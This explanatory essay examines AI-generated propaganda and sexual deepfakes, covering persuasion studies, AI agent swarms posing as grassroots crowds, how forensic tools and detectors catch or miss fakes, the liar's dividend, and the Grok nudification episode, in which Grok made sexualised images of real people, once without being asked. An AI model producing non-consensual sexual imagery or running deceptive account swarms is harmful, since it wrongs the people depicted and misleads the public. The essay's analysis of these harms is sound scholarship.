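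The cost of reaching people also limits how much campaigns can save with AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) counts the cost of both reaching people and persuading them. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) gives its estimates as $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with AI, against $100 by traditional methods, a saving of a quarter to a half. A model can write a message for almost nothing, so nearly all the remaining cost must come from finding an audience. Models have improved since, and *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that they were more persuasive than standard campaign ads. A more persuasive model lowers the cost per persuaded voter even if reaching each voter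 costs the same.

There is no good evidence that a covert campaign has used AI to change many people's minds. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) concludes from the lack of visible effects that persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. That conclusion is too strong, because a change of a tenth of a percentage point in national opinion would go unnoticed but could still decide a very close election.

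### Tailoring

The fear that propagandists would write a different message for every voter predates chatbots. It became widespread after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that used Facebook data to target voters. Writing that many messages by hand was impractical, but generative models can produce a million versions as easily as one.

So far, experiments have found little benefit in tailoring messages to the reader. In a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain, which Simon describes, 19 language models argued for positions on hundreds of political issues. Models that included more facts were more persuasive, but fitting the argument to someone's attitudes and demographic group made little difference. Argyle (2025) compared several kinds of AI persuasion, including customised messages and interactive conversations. All of them changed attitudes, but neither customisation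 nor conversation did much better than a single generic message.

The two studies had different results for conversation, which was 41% to 52% more effective than a fixed message in the British study. Personalisation made little difference in either study. One possible reason is that a good argument tends to work on most people, so tailoring it to each person adds little. Someone's age and party may also be poor guides to which argument will persuade them.

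But these experiments don't test whether tailoring gets more people to read a message, because the participants had agreed to take part and would read whatever they were shown. On social media, tailoring might increase a post's reach without making it more persuasive, since people may stop scrolling for a post about their own town or job.

Campaigns also tailor messages to groups, which is simpler and probably more useful. DCWeekly slanted its articles to appeal to particular American readers, and CopyCop published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. A translation can be worthwhile even if it is no more persuasive than the original, because it reaches people who couldn't read the original.

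The most ambitious known plans for individual tailoring come from GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal documents leaked in 2025. According to Detector Media's summary of a Foreign Affairs essay, GoLaxy built profiles of hundreds of US lawmakers and other public figures, and could generate messages to match each person's psychology and politics. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign tailored this way by November 2025. GoLaxy has a product to sell, so its documents may also describe things it only hopes to do.

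### Text, pictures and video

All the propaganda and chatbot experiments above tested written messages. Real campaigns use a lot of pictures, audio and video, so the results may not apply to some of the most common fakes. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examines 112 cases, of which 58 misrepresented the actions or views of well-known politicians. Most often, these used AI to imitate the politician in video or audio, for instance to announce a policy that did not exist. Such fakes are probably easier to notice and report than AI-written text, so they may make up a smaller share of all AI disinformation than of these 112 cases.

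A chatbot gives reasons, which a reader can check or reject, while a fake video appears to be evidence that something happened. The video also takes only seconds to watch, so viewers don't have to stay for a 14-minute argument. Video is therefore better suited than text to spreading an invented story, but less suited to changing someone's mind about a policy. The Utah experiment with real and synthetic speakers tested video, but its speakers argued for and against a ballot measure and did not fake an event.

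The evidence on output is also mixed. DCWeekly's increase was in written articles, while Graphika's cases include synthetic news presenters, cartoons and imitated celebrities. AI saves much more labour on video than on articles, because propagandists could not easily copy footage of something that never happened, as they could an article.

### Imitating a crowd

People base their opinions on what others seem to think, as well as on arguments and evidence. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026) that groups of AI agents could exploit this by imitating a grassroots movement.

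Older networks of automated accounts, called botnets, mostly repeat the same messages on a schedule, so platforms can catch them by looking for accounts that behave too much alike. In a swarm, each agent would have a lasting identity and a record of its earlier conversations. The agents would work toward a common goal on several platforms with little human supervision, but they would write in different styles and at different times. They could also test many versions of a message and share the one that got the best response with the rest of the swarm.

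The danger is that readers mistake accounts run by one operator for independent people. When fifty people reach the same conclusion separately, that is some evidence that they are right, so a reader who can't tell that one operator controls all fifty accounts will give a single opinion the weight of fifty. Repetition alone also makes a claim seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have long exploited this effect by posting identical text from many accounts. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines what happens when AI rewords each copy, which makes the repetition harder to spot.

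There is little evidence that anyone has built a full swarm. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms they foresee as conditional. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which concerns Africa, finds that components such as memory, planning and consistent personas are emerging, but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. It also distinguishes swarms from campaigns in which people make the decisions and AI writes the posts, a category that includes most known cases. According to the training company AI CERTs, agents in a University of Southern California simulation worked out their own strategy after being told only to support a candidate. This suggests that such agents can coordinate, but a simulation can't show whether real people would believe them.

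Sneer Review, one of Graphika's cases, came close to creating an artificial crowd. The operation, which probably originated in China, used ChatGPT to write short posts and then comments on them in English, Chinese and Urdu. Graphika later saw accounts on X using the same method both to support and to attack China, and to promote several other causes, so a commercial firm was probably working for several clients at once. The accounts drew little engagement apart from artificial amplification.

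Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could overcome limits that held back human operators. Their example is the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The agency had hundreds of staff and plenty of posts, but most of its material went to the same small group of people, and producing more would not have changed that. A swarm of AI agents would do better only if the agents could find new communities, win followers there and keep their trust. Schroeder and colleagues think agents could do this, but that claim needs testing on real users more than any other part of their argument.

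The persuasion experiments don't settle the question either, because they tested one chatbot talking to one person. A swarm might persuade people without long conversations, just by showing them many apparently unconnected accounts that agree. Researchers could test this by showing volunteers a mock discussion forum, varying how many of its members were AI agents with the same goal, and measuring what the volunteers then believed most people thought.

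## Can automated fakes be detected?

A fake made by hand usually combines material from several sources, and forensic examiners look for places where the parts don't match. A generative model can produce a whole picture in one process, which leaves no such mismatches. Detectors therefore look for fainter statistical traces, which are easier to lose.

### How examiners find hand edits

Someone who wants to hide an object in a photograph often covers it with a patch copied from elsewhere in the same picture. To find the copy, an examiner's software divides the picture into small overlapping blocks and searches for near-identical pairs. Two blocks of clear sky may match by chance, so the software looks for a group of matching pairs that lie the same distance apart in the same direction.

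JPEG compression can expose a part pasted in from another photograph. JPEG divides a picture into squares of eight by eight pixels, describes each square as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of some number. If a camera rounds to multiples of 5 and an editing program later rounds the results to multiples of 3, the values 5, 10, 15 and 20 become 6, 9, 15 and 21, so 3, 12 and 18 almost never occur. A part of the picture with many 3s and 12s probably came from a different file.

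Pasted parts rarely fit at their original size, and resizing leaves a trace too. When an editor enlarges a head, the editing software has to fill in new pixels, typically by averaging their neighbours. If it doubles the width, about every second pixel is the average of the pixels on either side. Photographs don't normally have this regular pattern, so detection software can find it even when the join is invisible.

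An examiner can check light and shadow without special software by drawing straight lines from points on each shadow through the matching points on the object that cast it. If the scene has one light source, all these lines should meet at a single point, and the lines from a pasted figure usually miss it. The faked picture of John Kerry and Jane Fonda failed a simpler version of this test.

Shadows remain visible in poor copies, but a screenshot can erase the traces of compression and resizing. Those traces also show only that somebody edited the picture, and newspapers crop and brighten photographs every day. The best evidence is still the original, such as Ken Light's negative of Kerry.

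### What detectors look for instead

A fully generated picture has the same compression history throughout because no part of it was pasted in. Its shadows may be wrong, but a model trained on millions of photographs often gets them roughly right.

Most detectors are themselves models, trained on large collections of real and generated pictures. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) lists several traces that such models can use. One arises because many generators start with a small, coarse version of a picture and enlarge it in steps. This leaves regular relations between neighbouring pixels across the whole image, whereas enlarging a head in a manual edit leaves similar relations only in the head. Some detectors look for the same regularities in the picture's frequency spectrum, which shows how much of the picture is broad shapes and how much is fine detail.

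Another method tests whether a generator could easily have made the picture. Stable Diffusion includes one component that shrinks an image to a compact code and another that expands the code back into an image. The detector runs the picture through both and measures how much it changes. A picture made by a similar model tends to come out almost unchanged, while a photograph loses more detail.

*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested a training-free detection method on 800 photographs and 700 generated images. It reports AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real picture. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The better version of the method scored 0.825, which fell to 0.776 after heavy JPEG compression. Changing how the software measured the difference between images moved the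 score by 0.085, more than the compression did.

### Why detectors miss fakes

A detector learns the traces of the generators in its training data, and new generators may leave different ones. "The detectors become out of date," the computer scientist Siwei Lyu told CJR, a journalism magazine, if they haven't been trained on the new kind of data. Miyachi and Uys, whose company sells a detector, tested versions of it from different dates on media from generators that were not in the oldest version's training data. The newest image version scored an AUC of 0.902, against 0.842 for one from the previous November. Retraining therefore helps, but developers have to repeat it as new generators appear.

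Compression makes fakes harder to detect because it discards the fine detail that contains many of the traces. *FAIR* (2026) describes JPEG as a filter that destroys the fine textures some detectors depend on. *TextRich* (2026) found that compression harmed the best detector in its comparison more than the other kinds of processing tested. Miyachi and Uys's image detector scored 0.936 on original files, 0.855 on compressed ones and 0.799 on shrunken ones. Social networks routinely compress and shrink the pictures people upload.

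Partial edits are even harder to detect, because most of the picture is a real photograph. In the 4chan study, Cui and colleagues identified 15,902 images as sexual fakes. The general detector missed 2,363 of them, about 15%, which the team found with a second detector trained specifically to recognise undressing edits.

The second detector made no mistakes on undressing edits in its validation test, but the test was probably small and similar to the training data, since the researchers had only 206 example images, all from the same board. The 15% is not the general detector's true miss rate, because nobody knows how many fakes both detectors missed, or how many of the 2,363 were real photographs that the second one misjudged. Still, the result suggests that a detector built for one kind of edit can find many fakes that a general one misses.

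### How well people do

People's accuracy varies as much as that of detectors, depending on which pictures they see. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants correctly identified 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs. Their accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32% to 99%. It did not exceed 92% on any photograph, because a photograph rarely contains anything that proves it is real, while a fake can contain an obvious mistake, such as a malformed hand.

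Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found much lower accuracy. The 165 participants completed 233 sessions, judging 20 pictures in each from a set of 120 photographs and AI images chosen to be difficult. They were right 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and improved little with repeated attempts. They looked at each picture for about seven seconds, probably longer than most people do in a social media feed.

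The deliberately hard selection explains much of the gap between 76% and 54%, so neither figure is a general measure of human ability. Such figures also go out of date quickly. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), which tested people on portraits from systems available in July 2025, calls its results a snapshot because both the models and people's experience of them keep changing. People have done no better with recent political video. In the Utah experiment, most people who watched the deepfakes thought they were real.

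### Detectors on fakes in circulation

Companies often advertise their detectors as at least 98% accurate, but usually on pictures unlike those people argue about online. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test built from media that people had flagged as suspicious. It contained 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Most came from users of a free checking service, who often submitted media because they couldn't tell whether it was real.

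Freely available image detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.56 AUC on this test, compared with 0.94 to 0.99 on their developers' own tests. The best commercial tools correctly classified about 82% of images, 78% of videos and 89% of audio clips. The audio figure is slightly inflated because some of the clips were labelled with the help of commercial detectors.

Chandra and colleagues estimated that human analysts would be right at least 90% of the time. They inferred this from how rarely their own labellers disagreed, without testing any analysts. The labellers could search for the original and set aside anything they couldn't decide on, so the estimate reflects investigation more than the ability to spot fakes by eye.

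Some of the accuracy gap between free and commercial tools came from poor tuning. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that adjusting the training of one free image detector raised its accuracy from 63% to 81%, almost level with the best commercial one.

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant test for political fakes, using 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media. The best commercial image tool was right 93.5% of the time, but about 86% of the images were fake, so a tool that called every image fake would have scored about 86%. Only four of the nine commercial image tools beat that score. Calling every video fake would have scored about 82%, and none of the three commercial video tools beat that.

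Some of these tools were better than their accuracy suggests. OpenAI's GPT-5 had an AUC of 0.966 but an accuracy of only 84.6%, which means it was very good at ranking fakes above real pictures, but its cut-off between the two was in the wrong place. Researchers can correct the cut-off because they know which pictures are fake, but an ordinary user with a single picture can't tell where it should be.

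The newest large test, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tried 24 detectors on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 photographs of similar subjects. It included ten conventional image detectors and 14 multimodal models, which can read both pictures and text. Six of the multimodal models specialised in forensics.

| Detectors | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
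| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten image detectors, average | 28% | 12% |
| Six forensic multimodal models, average | 39% | 18% |
| Eight general multimodal models, average | 52% | 6% |
| Best overall (Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 60% | 1.6% |

All ten image detectors did worse in this test than on older image collections. One detector's accuracy, with real and fake pictures weighted equally, fell from an average of 95% on those collections to 61%. On 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the 24 detectors were wrong, so checking a picture with several tools will often produce the same mistake.

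General models did better partly because they used clues outside the picture. One classified an image of the Hollywood sign on fire as fake partly on the basis that the sign had survived. When Yu and colleagues cropped away the surrounding post, including captions and visible watermarks, the general models' detection rate on the affected fakes fell by 13 percentage points, while the image detectors' rate rose by 5. Some of the models may also have been trained on these fakes, or on articles debunking them. None of this would help detect a fake picture of a private person that no newspaper has covered.

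Detectors again did badly on partial edits. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited pictures, and a useful detector would accept the original and reject the edit. For 17 of the 20, most detectors accepted both. None of the 24 detectors could distinguish one original from an edited version in which somebody had removed two parked vehicles, then submitted the picture as proof that they had cleared a fire hazard.

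This test did not include the commercial tools that journalists use, but other tests have found similar problems with those. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) reports the results of more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen tools. The tools caught many simple fakes and did particularly well on audio, but most missed AI edits to real pictures, including an altered photograph of an arrested woman that the White House posted.

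Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five tools on 15 genuine news pictures of the war between the United States and Iran, and on a misleading AI edit they made of each. Sightengine accepted every genuine picture but caught only five of the 15 edits. ScamAI caught 12 edits but wrongly flagged six genuine pictures as fake.

AI or Not did best, catching all 15 misleading edits and wrongly flagging one genuine picture. But it also flagged 13 of the 15 pictures in which the journalists had used an AI tool only to improve the lighting and blur the background. The scenes in those pictures were real, so whether the flags were mistakes depends on whether the user wanted to detect any AI editing or only misleading edits. With only 15 pictures of each kind, one result changes a tool's score by almost seven percentage points, so the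 ranking of the tools is uncertain.

### Why most flagged pictures may be real

The chance that a flagged image is fake depends on both the detector's error rates and how common fakes are among the images it checks. If a platform scans 100,000 images, of which 1 in 1,000 is fake, a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real images would flag about 95 fakes and 4,995 real images. Only about 2% of the flagged images would be fake.

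- Of the 100 fakes, it flags 95.
- Of the 99,900 real images, it flags 4,995.
- So 95 of the 5,090 flagged images are fake, or 1.9%.

This imaginary detector catches far more fakes than any in Yu and colleagues' test, and flags fewer real pictures than many of them do. With the error rates of their best performer, Gemini, the platform would flag 60 fakes and about 1,570 real images, so just under 4% of the flagged images would be fake. Fakes are no easier to detect in video. Miyachi and Uys report that when they set their detector to flag only 1% of real videos, it caught 24% of the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024.

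The results are very different for a fact-checker who receives only suspicious pictures. If half of them are fake, 95% of the pictures the imaginary detector flags will be fake. At Gemini's rates the figure is 97%, but a pass is much less reliable. Out of 100 fakes and 100 real pictures, 40 fakes and about 98 real ones would pass, so 29% of those that passed would be fake.

Detectors are useful for deciding which doubtful pictures to investigate. On a platform where almost every picture is real, however, a detector's result is a poor basis for removing a picture unless a person or other evidence confirms it.

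Some checkers look for a signal that the generator added on purpose, rather than guessing. Google's and OpenAI's tools read watermarks and provenance records, according to the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, but a missing signal doesn't prove that a picture is real.

### What detection is worth for each harm

Detection helps most when the harm depends on people believing something false. In November 2026, a video seemed to show the Democratic politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez putting her bare feet on a desk. Lead Stories' *FAKE AOC Bare Feet On Desk Video Is AI Faceswap* (2026) traced it to an older clip of an adult-content creator. A month earlier, a man in another video gave his name as Zyon Lewis and claimed to be a former student of the Senate candidate James Talarico. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026)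 reported that the real Zyon Lewis said he wasn't the person shown.

Both corrections relied on evidence that anyone could understand without trusting software. The older clip served the same purpose as Light's negative, but a fully generated scene has no such original to find. A correction also has to reach the people who saw the fake, and it may not remove their bad impression of the fake's target.

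Proving that an intimate image is fake does not undo the main harm, which occurs even when viewers know the image is fake. Proof can still help a victim whose employer or relatives believe the image is real.

A detector could help a platform find sexual fakes before anyone reports them, but it can't determine whether the person shown consented. It might flag a picture of an imaginary person and pass a real photograph that a former partner posted out of revenge. It is also likely to miss many undressing edits. Once someone reports an image, hash matching can find copies of it whether or not AI was involved.

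Detecting a covert campaign is a different problem, because it means identifying a hidden sponsor. Plenty of honest people use AI to write or translate, so AI text on a website is little evidence of who runs it. The researcher Mike Perkins, whom The New York Times interviewed, has also found text detectors unreliable. Even a perfect detector would not have flagged the human-written articles that the Russian site DCWeekly copied in its first months, although they served the same deception. Shared servers, false author names and chatbot instructions left in the text by mistake are better evidence of a campaign, because they can connect the text to an operator.

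### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also make it easier for people to deny things that really happened by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. Walker quotes Nate Persily, co-director of Stanford Law School's AI initiative, as saying that this worries him more than people being fooled by fakes.

The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured what happens when politicians dismiss real scandals as misinformation, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which a politician had said something embarrassing. Some then saw such a statement, written by the researchers but attributed to the politician. It either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents.

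When participants had read about the scandal, both kinds of denial raised support for the politician, by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no denial said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw one. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologising, but it didn't consistently make people doubt the story, so some may just have wanted an excuse to back the politician. In a further test, a fact-check could eliminate the gain in support.

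Video was much harder to deny. Calling a video a deepfake helped the politician in only one of four tests, in late 2022, when more participants had heard of deepfakes than in early 2021. This result is the most reassuring but also the most likely to be out of date. Anyone can now make a convincing video from a photograph, so claims that a video is fake should sound more plausible. Repeating the experiment would test whether they do.

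Detectors can make such denials more credible. During the Iran war, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to disprove rumours that a missile strike had killed or maimed him. Blachez and colleagues report that social media users ran the video through the detector Hive, which rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and cited the result as proof that he was dead. Other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was genuine. A filter that slightly blurred the background had apparently caused the detector's error.

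Someone who wants to discredit a real picture can try several tools and publish only the result that suits them. In Blachez and colleagues' test, three tools wrongly flagged six, three and one of the 15 genuine pictures. Between six and ten of the pictures were therefore flagged by at least one tool, depending on how much these errors overlapped. So even if each tool is usually right about real photographs, someone who tries several will often find one that is wrong.

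Detectors can also help defend genuine footage. In September 2026, a note on X labelled as fake a video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising two Californian politicians. For *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026), Lead Stories ran the original through six detectors, all of which classified it as real. It also found that news outlets had reported his remarks. The reporting was probably the stronger evidence, since detectors miss many fakes and tend to miss the same ones.

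Nobody can check an accusation of fakery that doesn't identify the images. On 21 October 2026, four days after serious riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the riots. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he didn't say which images he meant. He may well have been right about some, since fakes often circulate after such events, but such a vague accusation also casts doubt on genuine footage.

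## Is the harm different in kind or only in quantity?

Some researchers think most of the alarm about AI fakes is misplaced, because people could already make convincing fakes and most fakes never reach many people. This argument is strong for political misinformation but weak for sexual images.

### The case that little has changed

People have worried about faked photographs for more than a century. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan mention a 1912 US bill that would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent, but it died in the Senate. Victorian portrait studios had routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists, as the philosopher Claire Benn points out in *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent* (2025).

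Political fakes can do great damage without AI. In 2016, a version of a speech by the governor of Jakarta circulated with one word removed, which made him seem to criticise the Koran. He lost his office and went to prison for blasphemy, as the philosophers Regina Rini and Leah Cohen recount in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*. In misinformation about the 2024 US election, the News Literacy Project, an American educational group, found cheapfakes (fakes made without AI) seven times as often as AI-generated content, according to Kapoor and Narayanan.

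Cost was not much of an obstacle either. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that replicating a deceptive AI fake by other means would cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The magician who made the fake Biden phone message said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. That is a large saving in percentage terms, but a few hundred dollars would have deterred few campaigns. The consultant who hired the magician faced a $6 million fine, far more than the recording cost. *Generative Propaganda*, a 2025 paper unrelated to the DCWeekly study of the same name, found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious to limit such legal and reputational risks.

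In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. Extra supply matters only if people want more misinformation than they can find, and plenty is already free online. Yet the average internet user consumes very little of it, while a small group, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, consumes most. AI doesn't give anyone more time to read, so new fakes mostly compete with old ones for the same audience.

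They also argue that AI can make reliable news more appealing. Because people see far more reliable content than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance. Suppose someone reads 98 accurate articles and two misleading ones. If the accurate ones become 1% more appealing, that person reads about one more accurate article. The misleading ones would have to become about 50% more appealing for that person to read one more misleading article.

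An accurate article about the weather does not correct a false story about a president's yachts, but this comparison treats each extra accurate article as offsetting an extra false one. A single fake can do harm if it appears at the right moment, even when misinformation is a tiny part of what people read.

### How well the sceptics' case has aged

Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that many people had predicted. Later evidence mostly supports this conclusion. AI ads had no obvious effect on the 2026 midterms, covert campaigns that rely on AI have mostly struggled to find an audience, and tailoring messages to individuals has added little.

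Two parts of the case are weaker now than the rest. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates don't cover the lifelike, minute-long videos of 2026. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier called it entirely speculative that chatbots might form relationships with people and then feed them misinformation. Chatbots have since out-argued elite debaters, though only in experiments.

The sceptics acknowledge other limits. Kapoor and Narayanan think their argument about demand fits best in close, polarised races where the parties already reach voters equally well. It fits less well in an election for a county office, where voters may know little about the candidates and see few other ads. Simon, Altay and Mercier relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and could not rule out larger effects elsewhere.

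Both works treat non-consensual sexual images as a separate problem. Their main argument, that attention is scarce, doesn't cover these images, because a sexual fake can wrong someone even if it gets no attention. Nudification also makes the 1912 bill look less like a needless panic, since the bill would have punished editing without consent, which is the central wrong in nudification.

### Is Grok like a pen?

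In early January 2026, an X user called DogeDesigner defended Grok against complaints about its sexualised images. "That's like blaming a pen for writing something bad," the user wrote, arguing that the person holding the pen decides what to write. Elon Musk replied with a warning to users about illegal content.

Belanger (2026), in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, objects that a pen writes exactly what its user wants, while an image generator can give different results for the same request. In August 2025, for example, Grok made nude images of Taylor Swift without being asked to. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to most of the Grok episode, in which users asked for undressed pictures and Grok produced them.

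A better reply is that the user does very little of the work. In a post that Soap Central's *We're not kidding* reproduces, DogeDesigner adds that the result "depends a lot on what you put in". Users usually put in somebody else's photograph and a few words, and Grok produced the rest. That is more like commissioning a picture from an artist than writing with a pen. The company running Grok is like the artist because it receives each request, makes the image on its own computers and can refuse, whereas a pen maker never sees what its customers write.

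The comparison fits open-weight models better, because their makers never see users' requests. But the makers still chose what to train the models on and whether to release them.

Users are still responsible for what they do with Grok, even if xAI is also to blame. But when xAI sued a user in July, it was itself facing suits that blamed the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Oregon now argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Virginia alleges that the company saw "a market opportunity for more profits" in allowing such images, Harrison Dupré reports. The courts have not ruled on either claim.

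The pen argument is about who is to blame. Even if users deserved all the blame, the tool could still have greatly increased the number of victims.

### What automation changes for intimate images

The difficulty of manual editing protected many people, because few of those who might want to target them had the skill. Suppose a student knows 500 people, one of whom would make a sexual fake of her if it were easy. If one person in 1,000 can do it by hand, there is a 99.9% chance that this acquaintance can't. A tool that needs no skill removes that protection.

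Suppose an actress has a million fans, and the same share of them, one in 500, would make a fake. That is 2,000 people, about two of whom could do it by hand, so she was at risk even when few people had the skill. The numbers are invented, and a determined acquaintance could have learned to edit or asked a skilled stranger. But the example shows why increasing the number of possible makers changes much more for private people than for celebrities. The number of possible targets has also grown, because one ordinary snapshot is now enough.

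Lower prices have a similar effect. The site that employed human editors charged $20 a picture, so fakes of 30 classmates would cost $600. At the average of 31 cents a picture on the cheapest plans, they would cost about $9.

Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Editing that many by hand would have taken 3 million hours, assuming an hour per image.

- 3 million images would take 3 million hours.
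- One person working eight hours a day for 11 days works 88 hours.
- 3 million divided by 88 is about 34,000 people.

Simple edits take less than an hour, but even at five minutes each, the job would need about 2,800 people working full time. Nobody would have hired them, and few users would have spent even five minutes on most of these pictures. So the main effect of automation was to produce images that would not otherwise have existed. It probably also made impulsive abuse more common, since editing by hand gives a person time to reconsider.

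A generative model can also make a new image every time. A lawsuit alleges that one man used Grok to make 7,000 sexual images from one photograph of his stepdaughter, according to Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026). Making that many by hand, at an hour each, would take about three and a half years of full-time work. New images are harder to detect, too. X finds most child abuse material by comparing uploads with known images, as Belanger notes, and a newly generated picture has no earlier copy to match.

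Grok published each picture as soon as it made it, so users could request pictures in the replies to the person they wanted to harass. As the legal site Lawfare points out, each notification that person received was then a new instance of harassment. Someone who made a fake in Photoshop still had to decide to send or post it.

### The same changes applied to propaganda

Most of these changes matter less for political ads and covert campaigns, because the organisations behind them could already hire skilled people and still have to reach an audience.

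| What AI changes | Political ads | Covert campaigns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skill | Matters most to local candidates who can't afford a film crew | Matters most for video and for writing in foreign languages |
| Cost | Often small compared with the cost of airtime | Small compared with the cost of finding readers |
| Time | Campaigns can answer a rival's ad sooner | Sites can publish more articles |
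| Possible makers | Small committees and individual supporters can join in | Small groups can do work that once needed a large staff |
| Possible targets | Candidates for minor offices become practical targets | Campaigns can address more countries and communities |
| Fresh output | Matters little, since sponsors usually repeat an ad | Reworded posts are harder to spot than copies |
| Making and publishing in one step | Matters little, since sponsors still need to buy or earn attention | Matters little for posts, but chatbots can repeat false stories to people who ask about them |

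More propaganda posts don't have much effect unless more people read them. But if nudification site users make fakes of ten times as many people, ten times as many are wronged. More pictures of the same person don't increase the harm proportionally, although each is another file that can leak. The number of victims is therefore a better measure of harm than the number of images.

A swarm of AI-run accounts could be an exception, because its size is part of the deception. But staff with fake profiles could already imitate a crowd on a smaller scale, and no one yet knows whether AI can make the tactic much more effective.

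### What is wrong with a sexual deepfake?

Whether AI has created a new kind of harm also depends on why sexual fakes are wrong. The "pervert's dilemma" is Carl Öhman's puzzle about why a deepfake that nobody else can ever see seems worse than a private fantasy.

Öhman resolves this problem by looking beyond the two people involved. He argues that making a sexual deepfake is wrong even if that particular file does no damage, because sexual deepfakes belong to a wider system that degrades women. On this view, quantity can change the moral character of a single image, because a fake made as part of a large industry supports that system in a way that an isolated paste-up might not.

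Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, replies that a rich, powerful man would also be wronged by such a deepfake. So gender oppression can't be the whole explanation, though it may explain why most cases are especially serious. Kirkpatrick compares the private deepfake to harmless trespass. Someone who walks through your house without breaking anything still wrongs you, because you have the right to decide who comes in. People have similar authority over the use of their image. Kirkpatrick admits that this won't persuade readers who see a private deepfake as merely an extension of fantasy.

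Kirkpatrick also proposes a specific right against the "algorithmic conscription" of one's identity, which would make the harm of AI fakes different in kind. But a Photoshop composite also puts a real woman's face in a sexual scene without her permission, and her complaint seems no weaker when someone made the image by hand.

Part of Benn's case for requiring consent is that consenting to sex is different from consenting to a sexual image. If someone secretly films a couple having sex in a rented flat, that person wrongs them even though they agreed to the sex. Adding a filter to a nude photograph plainly doesn't remove the need for consent, and because photographs and doctored images lie on a continuum, Benn sees no point at which the requirement suddenly disappears. If Benn is right, a nude fake from 1998 and one from 2026 wrong the person shown in the same way.

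One of Benn's open questions is harder to dismiss as an old problem in a new form. A paste-up normally combines pictures of two people, but a generated body draws on thousands of training pictures. If people are still connected to their photographs after all that processing, everyone in the training data might have a claim against the sexual images a model produces. Benn suggests that the connection can become too weak, for instance if an image uses only one pixel of someone's skin colour, but leaves the question of where to draw the line for future work.

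Rini and Cohen argue that the harms of deepfakes were logically possible before, but that deepfakes make them a realistic threat to ordinary people. One such harm is having to speak when you would rather not. A politician who has to call a press conference to deny a grotesque video has suffered this harm even if everyone believes the denial. It can also occur when the invented words express what the person really thinks. Ken Paxton's ad based on James Talarico's real remarks came close to this. Labeling a deepfake would not entirely prevent this harm.

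Rini and Cohen describe the best candidate for a new kind of harm, though they call it the most speculative of the harms they discuss. Someone could show a victim a long series of slightly altered recordings of the victim's own life, until the victim stops trusting their memory. Rini and Cohen cite an experiment in which people signed false confessions after seeing a faked video of themselves cheating in a gambling game. Researchers can fake one such video by hand, but altering somebody's recordings week after week would hardly be practical without automation.

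### What US law already recognises

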